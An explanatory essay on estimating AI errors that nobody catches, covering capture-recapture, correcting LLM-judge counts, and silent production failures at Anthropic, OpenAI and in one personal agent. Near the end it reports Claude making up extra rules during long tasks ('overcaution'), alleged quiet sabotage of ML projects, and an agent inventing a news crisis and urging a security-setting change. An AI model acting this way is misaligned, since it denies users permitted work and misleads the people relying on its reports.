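*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests whether reviewers miss planted bugs as often as real ones. Twelve language models reviewed code for computer chips, in which the real bugs were mistakes other language models had made while writing the code. On identical designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. A developer relying on the planted bugs would therefore have estimated that about nine real bugs were missed, a third of the true number. A planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, such as a plus sign to a minus, while a language model's own bug is part of code that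 the model produced to look right. The same difference probably exists in prose. If someone changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, the rest of the paragraph still supports 5 mg, but a model that gets the dose wrong will often write the rest of the paragraph to match.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and people found these harder to catch than the natural bugs in the comparison set. But human raters had already noticed every natural bug in that set, so the comparison leaves out the undetected bugs that the method is meant to count. This makes it weaker evidence than the test on chip designs. Developers who want more realistic planted errors could use past errors that went unnoticed for a long time.

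Planting errors also makes errors more common than they normally are. People overlook a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer who encounters a planted error in every fifth document may be more alert than usual. A developer can avoid this by planting errors sparingly, but then has to wait much longer for a usable estimate.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate even when nobody knows where any of the errors are. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, considers a book with M misprints. One proofreader notices each misprint with probability p and finds A of them, and the other notices each with probability q and finds B. If they work independently, the expected number that both find is M × p × q. Call the number they actually have in common C. Setting A = Mp, B = Mq and C = Mpq gives

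M ≈ A × B / C

missed by both ≈ (A − C)(B − C) / C.

If one proofreader finds 24 misprints and another finds 20, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. Together they have found 32, so about 8 remain undetected. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* explains the same answer more intuitively. The first proofreader found 12 of the 20 misprints that the second one found, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the misprints, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40.

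Biologists call this capture–recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count migrating fish, and Lincoln did so independently in 1930 for waterfowl.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two people separately read the same 80 conversations with the ordering agent, without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts. One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations. Together the readers flagged 16, so they should have missed only about one. This is reassuring if the two readers were independent, but they used the same transcripts and the same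 codebook, and the formula can't account for a kind of defect that the codebook led both of them to miss.

Shared blind spots always make the estimate too low. If the book in the proofreading example also contained 40 wrong dates that neither proofreader would recognise, they would still find 24 and 20 misprints, with 12 in common, and still estimate a total of 40 errors. The true total would be 80, and they would have missed 48 errors instead of 8.

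The blind spot need not be complete. Suppose a document has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 60 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. The reviewers never confer, and whether one of them catches a given error has no influence on the other. On average:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Found by each reviewer | 18 | 6 | 24 |
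| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Missed by both | 0.2 | 48.6 | 48.8 |

The formula gives 24 × 24 / 16.8, or about 34 errors, which implies that the reviewers missed 3, but they actually missed 49. Their lists overlap heavily because both consist mostly of easy errors, and the more the lists overlap, the fewer missed errors the formula predicts. The estimate is therefore sound only if the reviewers work separately and the errors are about equally hard to find. The second condition seldom holds for a language model's output.

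In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested capture-recapture models on inspections of requirements documents and compared the estimates with the actual number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

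Estimators for many reviewers look at how many errors only one person found, because a large number of such errors means more remain. Chung and colleagues point out that a few false alarms can badly distort the result, since usually only one person reports each false alarm. Their alternative follows the majority verdict on each item and estimates how many more verdicts would change if further reviewers joined. False alarms also distort the estimate when there are only two reviewers. If 4 of the 24 misprints reported by the first proofreader are not errors, the estimate should be 33, not 40.

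An estimate can also be too high if one reviewer checks mainly figures and the other mainly prose, because they will find few of the same errors however thorough they are. With AI reviewers, the usual danger is an estimate that is too low, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Correcting an automatic detector's count

Developers often have a language model check outputs, because it can go through all 10,000 for less than a person would charge to read a few hundred. A model in this role is called a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that it flags (its own detection rate), and its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it leaves alone. The share it flags is a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

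flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 8% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97. The true error rate is (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.60 − 0.03), or about 8.8%. The judge misses 40% of those errors, so about 3.5% of all outputs are wrong but unflagged.

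| Per 10,000 outputs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 526 | 351 | 877 |
| Correct | 274 | 8,849 | 9,123 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The flagged rate of 8% is close to the true rate of 8.8% only because 274 false alarms nearly cancel 351 misses. A judge can therefore estimate well how many outputs are wrong but identify poorly which ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a real case. A judge checking whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue made 24 mistakes, but 16 were in one direction and 8 in the other, so they partly cancelled and the measured rate was off by only 0.04.

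Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the usual practice is to report the share of answers the judge approves, without correcting for the judge's errors. In their example, a judge approves 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It would give a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time, and 87% to a model that is right 95% of the time. Uncorrected scores of this kind make weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse.

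To apply the correction, a developer needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have assessed. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs, used a tenth of the human votes for calibration, and estimated six models' true win rates. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. A model that won half its contests might therefore have an interval from 40% to 60%.

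Because human labels are expensive, the developer might do better to drop the judge and use the labels for an ordinary audit. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity to improve on that audit, Lee and colleagues' condition requires both to exceed about 85% even when half of all outputs are wrong, and about 96% when one in twenty is. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The judge in the example above would also fail. With the same number of human labels on randomly chosen outputs, its corrected estimate has almost twice the variance of an ordinary audit's.

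The correction magnifies mistakes in its inputs because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity statisticians call J. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags at random. When J is 0, the formula divides by zero, which is why *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts it to judges that do better than chance.

When errors are rare, specificity matters most. Suppose the developer estimated the specificity of 0.97 from 100 correct outputs, three of which the judge wrongly flagged. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.915 to 0.99. A specificity of 0.99 gives a corrected error rate of 12%, while 0.915 gives a rate below zero, meaning that false alarms alone could account for every flag.

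Such impossible results occurred in the study of recommenders, where the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. GPT-5.4 had a specificity of 0.968, so it would report a match in 3.2% of pairs even if none truly matched. The researchers therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 reported matches in less than 3.2% of pairs.

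The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the calibration set and on the outputs in question. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly, using a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hardly better than chance. In one of the biology comparisons, a correction that used the same calibration for both models ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. In simulations where the judge's accuracy differed enough between models, shared calibration gave worse results than no correction. A company takes this risk when it calibrates its judge on one version of its system and reuses the figures for the next.

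Fiedler finds that another estimator, PPI++, works better with weak judges. It starts with the error rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the rates at which the judge flags outputs overall and in that set. The fraction shrinks towards zero if the judge is useless, so such a judge does little harm. However, PPI++ needs fresh human labels for every system. Lee and colleagues show that estimators of this family become biased if the true error rate in the calibration set differs from that in the outputs being measured, while Rogan and Gladen's formula does not. Rogan and Gladen's formula is therefore better suited to an old calibration set, provided that the judge's accuracy hasn't changed.

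No correction can help if the detector never responds to the errors being counted. Zhang and colleagues found that their gate failed a conversation only if the ordering agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. The gate did not use the output of the language model that judged quality. In a later set of 220 conversations, that model noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 220. Because the gate flagged none, the formula estimates the true rate as zero or less, however many defects there were.

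### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Human labels are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them. One is to ask the model how sure it is. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. For a calibrated model,

expected error rate = average of (1 − confidence).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them with 95% confidence, 200 with 80% and 100 with 60%. If its confidence matches its accuracy, it should make 35 + 40 + 40 = 115 errors, a rate of 11.5%.

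*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer: the figure the model states with the answer, its reply when asked afterwards whether the answer is true, and the share of three further attempts that give the same answer. It also tests averaging the stated figure with that share. A model that states 90% confidence but repeats its answer in only one of the three further attempts would score about 62%.

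A second approach compares different models. If three models make independent errors and seldom hit on the same wrong answer, two of them agree mainly when both are right. The rate at which models 1 and 2 agree, g₁₂, is then roughly the product of their accuracies, and the accuracy of model 1 follows from the three rates of agreement:

accuracy of model 1 ≈ √(g₁₂ × g₁₃ / g₂₃).

If models 1 and 2 agree on 72% of questions, 1 and 3 on 63%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

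Dawid and Skene developed a more general method of this kind. It starts from a provisional set of answers, scores each source against them, gives the more reliable sources more weight, updates the answers, and repeats until the results stop changing. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) adapts the method to groups of language models, so that a developer can decide how much weight to give each model without known correct answers.

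How often a model agrees with the majority can closely track its accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four AI models on eye charts, asking which way each symbol pointed. Across eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the majority had a correlation of 0.998 with true accuracy. In the best example given, agreement was 97.2% and accuracy was 97.0%; in the worst, they were 44.2% and 43.0%. Part of this match was built in, since each model's own answers counted towards the majority. On one chart, every symbol pointed right, so the models' shared tendency to answer "right" would have produced agreement and high accuracy whether or not they could read the symbols.

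If that chart had pointed left, the same tendency would have produced confident agreement on wrong answers. Such agreement can make the formula overestimate accuracy. Suppose the three models above all give the same wrong answer to a tenth of the questions and perform as before on the rest. Model 1's true accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, but all three rates of agreement rise, and the formula now estimates Model 1's accuracy at 91%.

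These estimates still work if users start to ask harder questions, because a well-calibrated model becomes less confident and different models disagree more, which raises the estimated error rate as it should. The estimates fail when the correct answers change but the questions look familiar. Suppose a government changes the notice period for ending a tenancy after the models' training data were collected. Tenants ask the same questions as before, and the models still agree on the old answer with the same confidence. If the model in the earlier example is now right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, it makes 290 errors per 1,000 questions, but its confidence still implies 115. Only labels made after the change would reveal the difference, so a label-free estimate cannot replace an occasional audit.

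### Errors that no reviewer can recognise

Methods for counting undetected errors can miss a false claim that all specialists believe. Suppose a system tells engineers that a coating is safe up to 200 degrees, and every specialist wrongly agrees. An auditor who samples the claim passes it. Nobody plants it as a test error, because nobody knows it is false. Two independent reviewers both accept it, so comparing their lists of errors doesn't reveal it. The human label in a judge's calibration set is "correct", so if the judge did object, its objection would be scored as a false alarm. Other models agree with the claim because they learned from the same specialists.

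Some of the researchers state this limit outright. Chung and colleagues exclude errors that even unlimited resources would not detect, and Lee and colleagues define accuracy as whatever people would judge to be correct. Bajaj would call the inability to detect such errors structural, and holds that overcoming it takes a different kind of measurement. Without that measurement, such an error is counted only if it causes a failure in use. All five methods therefore estimate the detection rate among errors that someone could recognise. If other errors exist, the true d is lower, by an amount that none of the methods can estimate.

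## What happens to debugging when a fault raises no alarm?

A rough estimate of how many errors users miss doesn't show a developer what caused them. To repair a fault, she needs a signal that something has gone wrong, an example that reproduces the problem, and a link to a cause, which is usually a recent change to the system. A crash supplies all three. People notice because the program stops. It usually leaves a record of the input and the line of code where it stopped, so the developer can reproduce the crash. If the crashes began an hour after an update, the update is the most likely cause.

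A silent failure supplies none of them reliably:

- The service keeps answering, so the only signal is a few more complaints, and the number of complaints goes up and down anyway.
- Users who do complain often report only that the system seems worse lately, which an engineer cannot run as a test. Even an exact prompt may produce a good answer the second time.
- Weeks can pass before the signal is clear. By then the developer has released many other changes, and the latest one may have nothing to do with the fault.

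In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with incidents in its other cloud services.

| | Generative-AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
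| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Engineers took 1.7 times as long to deal with the AI incidents. Some of the gap arose because the services were new, with nearly half still in development or preview. But the symptoms are also harder to interpret. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned a bad answer without reporting an error. Worn-out hardware, a wrong setting, a bug in the code or a customer's misuse can all produce bad answers, so engineers can't tell from the symptom alone which team should investigate. Tickets from monitors typically name the failing service, and they changed teams less often than reports from people (9.3% against 14.3%).

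### Why a small fault leaves no signal

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and a fault degrades 0.8% of them. Assume that users notice 10% of the degraded answers and report 1% of those they notice. The number of reports is then

1,000,000 × 0.008 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 8.

Suppose also that the service receives 500 complaints on an ordinary day. If users complain independently of one another, that number varies by about √500, or 22, from day to day, so nobody will notice eight more. The other 7,992 degraded answers look normal in the company's records and may enter later training data as ordinary use.

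| Share of requests affected | Degraded answers | Noticed | Reported | Reports relative to random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 800 | 8 | 0.4 times |
| 4% | 40,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.8 times |
| 16% | 160,000 | 16,000 | 160 | 7 times |

At 16%, the daily total rises from 500 to 660 and the fault stands out. At 4%, a developer might suspect a fault after a few bad days in a row.

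Waiting for more data is of limited help. Over 30 days, the 0.8% fault adds 240 reports to the usual 15,000, which vary randomly by about 122. That increase would suggest a fault if the usual number were steady, but if the service grew by 2% over the month, it would receive 300 more reports without any fault.

Sorting the reports makes the fault easier to detect than looking only at the total. If the fault affects only the 8,000 daily requests that reach one group of servers, those requests would normally produce about four reports a day (0.8% of 500). With the fault, they produce 12. A count that high would occur by chance on about one day in a thousand, so the eight extra reports are noticeable within this group, though not in the total. However, the developer has to record which server produced each answer and think of sorting by server. If she tries hundreds of ways to divide the reports,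 a few of the resulting groups will look odd by chance.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

The shares of 0.8% and 16% come from a real incident, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three makes of chip and also offers them through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. In August 2025 it introduced three separate bugs within three weeks.

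The first was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4, initially 0.8% of them, to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Those servers gave worse answers. Some users complained in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback.

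On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the way the system spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly, while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

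The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear in the context. An answer in English might include a Thai greeting, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. The third bug, also on TPUs, could remove the most probable next token from consideration.

| Bug | Introduced | Fixed or reversed on Anthropic's own service | Models affected |
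|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | From 4 September, complete by 16 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Out-of-place tokens | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Missing top token | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The bug with the most conspicuous symptom lasted eight days, while the routing error lasted a month. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random decline. The engineers' count of the bugs changed as they worked. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 9 September that the company had found and resolved two separate issues, and added three days later that the second also affected Opus 3.

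The link to a recent change was misleading too. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. If they had made the connection and reversed the change, complaints would probably have fallen, but the routing error, by then 24 days old, would have kept affecting a small share of requests.

### A workaround that hid a deeper bug

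The third bug was older, but an earlier workaround had hidden it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. The software should always keep the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped that token when the randomness setting was zero, and added a workaround.

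The following August, engineers traced the problem to a difference in precision. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, set some steps to run with 32-bit numbers. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the top token could be lost. The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

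That exposed a different bug in the same part of the system. The software used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens quickly, with small inaccuracies allowed among the least probable. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The workaround from December had been masking these mistakes, so the engineers had no reason to suspect the operation until they correctly fixed something else.

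The bug was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Programmers call a bug that changes when they examine it a "heisenbug". The engineers eventually wrote a small program that showed the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. They also switched to an exact version of the operation, which was only slightly slower.

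Workarounds are common because customers want the service back before anyone has understood the fault. Among the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They mitigated 22.4% with improvised measures and 15.2% by going back to an earlier version. Engineers presumably fixed some of the underlying bugs later. Where they did not, the next engineer has to maintain a system without a record of why it works.

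### What the evaluations and the privacy rules kept from view

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries them on a small group of users before releasing them to everyone. None of this showed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If the model writes a wrong line of code and corrects it after the program fails, an evaluation that scores only the finished program counts this as a success, even though a person watching would notice the mistake and the extra steps.

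A fault can have very little effect on an evaluation score. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 tasks and the model passes 80% of them when it is working correctly. Random variation in the score is about 1.3 percentage points. If a fault affects 0.8% of the tasks and makes all of those fail, the pass rate falls by 0.6 points. If the model recovers on three in four of the affected tasks, the pass rate falls by less than 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from chance. A fault that affects 16% of tasks would lower the score by about 3 points even with the recoveries. But an evaluation run on correctly configured servers would show no fall at all, because the routing error lay between the users and the model.

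Engineers could have learned more by reading the bad conversations, but Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when they may do so, particularly if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. The company acknowledges that this kept engineers from the examples they needed. The controls have an obvious justification, since people tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their employers' secrets. But they restrict engineers most where errors have gone unnoticed, because users submit the conversations in which they noticed something. An audit of unflagged outputs, the most direct way to count missed errors, faces the same restriction.

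Developers can avoid part of the conflict by sending their own test prompts through the live system, or by using programs instead of people to search outputs for signs of trouble, such as characters from an unexpected alphabet. Neither method would find a plausible answer to the wrong question, because recognizing one requires knowing what the user wanted.

After the incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added tests for out-of-place characters before each release. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

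### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, about half a year later, to a different part of the system. Three changes in the software around the model had caused the problems, mostly in Claude Code. The model itself and the servers that ran it were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the program sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly worse results, which it accepted in exchange for speed, and the program displayed a notice about the change, so this was not strictly a silent failure. Many users still experienced it as an unexplained decline. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

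The second change, which Anthropic released on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude normally keeps a record of its reasoning during a working session, including its reasons for earlier edits. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of this record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text from earlier requests, and Anthropic believes this caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that some users were running through their usage allowance unusually fast.

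The faulty code had passed several reviews by people and by software, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which testers seldom create. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One, on message queuing, ran only on the company's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the version that customers had. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

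The third change was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A narrow set of tests can easily miss an effect of that size. With the 1,000-task evaluation above, the difference between two runs varies by about 1.8 points by chance, so a fall of 3 points would suggest a real decline but not prove it.

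Outsiders looking for the cause had even less evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, a user who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from studying code before editing it to editing first, and she connected the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the update affected only the display and that the model had still done the reasoning missing from the stored files. If he is right, Laurenzo described the symptoms correctly but blamed the wrong change, and only someone inside the company could have checked.

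InfoQ also quotes a user's warning about automated pipelines, in which one AI task feeds the next. Someone working with Claude directly sees a drop in quality and can step in, but in a pipeline the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later, when its origin is harder to find.

Anthropic then gave the faulty code to its automatic code reviewer. With access to the related parts of the codebase, Opus 4.7 found the bug, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is only one bug that the engineers already knew about, and they did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

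The company now requires more of its staff to use the exact version that customers use. It runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the standing instructions, and tests individual lines. Changes that might make Claude less capable get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

Anthropic promised better evaluations in 2025, but in 2026 its evaluations again missed the problem. The 2025 improvements may still have worked, because they concerned the servers, and this time the company could confirm at once that the servers were healthy. The new faults were in a layer that those improvements did not cover.

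### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

Wu's study of a personal-assistant agent shows the same pattern in more detail. The agent runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac, such as collecting research notes and sending its owner an evening digest. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures in which every automatic indicator stayed normal for a time. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks of its own configuration.

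A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures. The clues were remarks that, for example, a digest looked shallow or yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu began setting aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, without programming, and continued to find more failures this way than the automatic checks did.

The complexity of the code had little to do with how long a failure went undetected. The longest undetected failure lasted 60 days and affected backups to an external disk. macOS was blocking scheduled programs from accessing the disk, and Wu tested and rejected six other explanations before finding this in the operating system's log. macOS had also blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal. Wu's tools now record separately whether they found nothing or were blocked.

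The shortest case lasted 13 hours. The agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved for a control file. If that file contained any text, the model was instructed to answer with a brief acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another component removed such acknowledgements from outgoing messages. The user therefore received no reply to anything during that time, although every component worked as designed.

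For months, 67 of the 827 checks tested nothing and passed every time, because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong place and ran an empty instruction instead. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing no alarm.

Midway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks that existed beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that the checks added after each incident would wholly or largely block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases (87%). This is an assessment, not a count of repeats the checks stopped, but it fits Anthropic's experience, because developers write checks for faults they already know about.

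Repairs could also create new silent failures. After one incident, Wu added a shared routine that retried failed operations. When a retry failed, the routine passed on an error code that made about twenty scripts stop partway through without any message.

In four incidents, the system turned an internal problem into a plausible false report. The invented crisis at Hugging Face began with a single malformed character in text the agent had collected. The character broke a request to the language model, and the model later turned the resulting error messages into a news story. In another case, the software had stored an automatic alert as part of a chat. When the user asked about something unrelated 36 minutes later, the model produced a reply that was framed as a follow-up to the alert and included an instruction to change a security setting on his computer. In a third, the system generated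 an announcement of a software release that had never happened.

For debugging, a false report is worse than no report because it directs attention away from the fault. A reader of the digest would have checked whether Hugging Face was in trouble, and would have had no reason to look for a bad character or a misplaced log message. A false report can also be right by accident. Weeks later, the security setting that the model had recommended turned out to be close to the real cause of the failed backups, although the model had no information about the backups.

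The study covers one system over eight weeks, and Wu is both the study's author and the system's owner. Claude helped build the system and write the account of each incident, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent person checked the classifications, though the records are public. Wu also warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Many products have no one who reads the output every day and knows what it should contain.

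### Complaints without a clear cause

Sometimes users complain and the developer finds no fault large enough to explain the complaints. In autumn 2025, people reported that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had got worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the investigation that followed. The company began it even though neither its own use of Codex nor its main product statistics showed a problem.

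OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup its customers used. To reduce the number of possible causes, it removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on for some users. It also linked each feedback report to the hardware that had produced the answer, the kind of sorting that makes eight reports noticeable. The team found several problems but no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, accuracy fell when the program repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun to attach more tools to Codex, while OpenAI's tests favoured simpler setups. Complaints can therefore increase partly because people are using a system differently.

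*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, a user outside the company, describes a fault that the investigation missed. From 1 October 2025, a security feature in Codex deleted certain settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. On some specialised setups, programs that Codex started could no longer find the fast versions of these libraries and used slow ones without warning. In his test, one calculation took 11 times as long. Codex deleted the settings before it began logging, so its log contained no trace of the deletion.

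OpenAI evaluated every version of Codex from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, which introduced the fault. The test machines probably did not depend on the deleted settings, in which case the evaluations could not have revealed the problem. The user reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it the next day, a hundred days after the faulty version appeared. OpenAI's release notes confirm the fault and the fix, but the measurements of its effect are the user's own. The fault can't explain the complaints from September, which predate it.

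A developer may also have weakened a system on purpose. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it limited the model's help with some AI research without telling the affected users, and withdrew the hidden limits two days later. In November, users complained that Claude was quietly spoiling long machine-learning projects. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), the company denied having trained Claude to sabotage work. It attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic had seen this in two models and was working on a fix.

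A silent fault may also come from a limit the developer set on purpose. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that, during training, it had held back the later Fable 5.2's skill in some areas of AI development. A user with a spoiled project can't tell a hidden limit from a weak skill, a bug or an ordinary mistake. Asking the model doesn't help, because its apology, Breunig argues, is not evidence of anything. The model composes its explanation from the same conversation and normally can't see the servers or settings behind it.

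### What can known incidents show?

All of these failures were eventually discovered. They show that a fault can pass code review, thousands of tests and weeks of use by a company's own staff, but not how often this happens.

Wu's percentages are particularly easy to misread because they cover only the failures that escaped testing and were later noticed. Suppose a system develops 100 faults. Tests catch 80 before release, people find 14 of the remaining 20, and monitors detect the other six. People have then found 70% of the silent failures, although tests caught most of the faults. If another 50 faults are never noticed, the figure is still 70%. Similarly, the finding that existing checks prevented none of the incidents comes from a collection that excludes everything the checks did prevent.

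Typical delays are probably longer than the recorded ones. As Wu acknowledges, a study cannot include faults that are still undetected when it ends. The agent had also been running only since early March 2026, so no failure could have lasted much more than three months.

Small faults are also missing. Anthropic's routing error also affected customers who used Claude through Amazon, where it reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and through Google, where it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a fault affecting 0.18% of requests would produce about two reports per million requests. Anthropic probably found the error on those platforms only because the same error had become large on its own platform. A company with only the small version might never have discovered it.

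Companies also choose which incidents to write about, and Anthropic notes that it does not usually publish this much technical detail. Chen's study depends least on such choices among the sources here, because it draws on hundreds of thousands of internal records. But it too contains only detected incidents.

A developer could measure the missing part by planting faults. She might degrade 0.8% of the requests in a test copy of the system and see whether the monitoring responds. Wu tried something similar with 16 planted faults, ten that repeated earlier incidents and six that targeted suspected weaknesses. The system detected all 16, but only after Wu added checks for the ones it missed at first. However, engineers can plant only the faults they can imagine, and 12 of the 15 incidents Wu reviewed were of a kind nobody had thought to check for.

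## How do undetected errors affect the next model?

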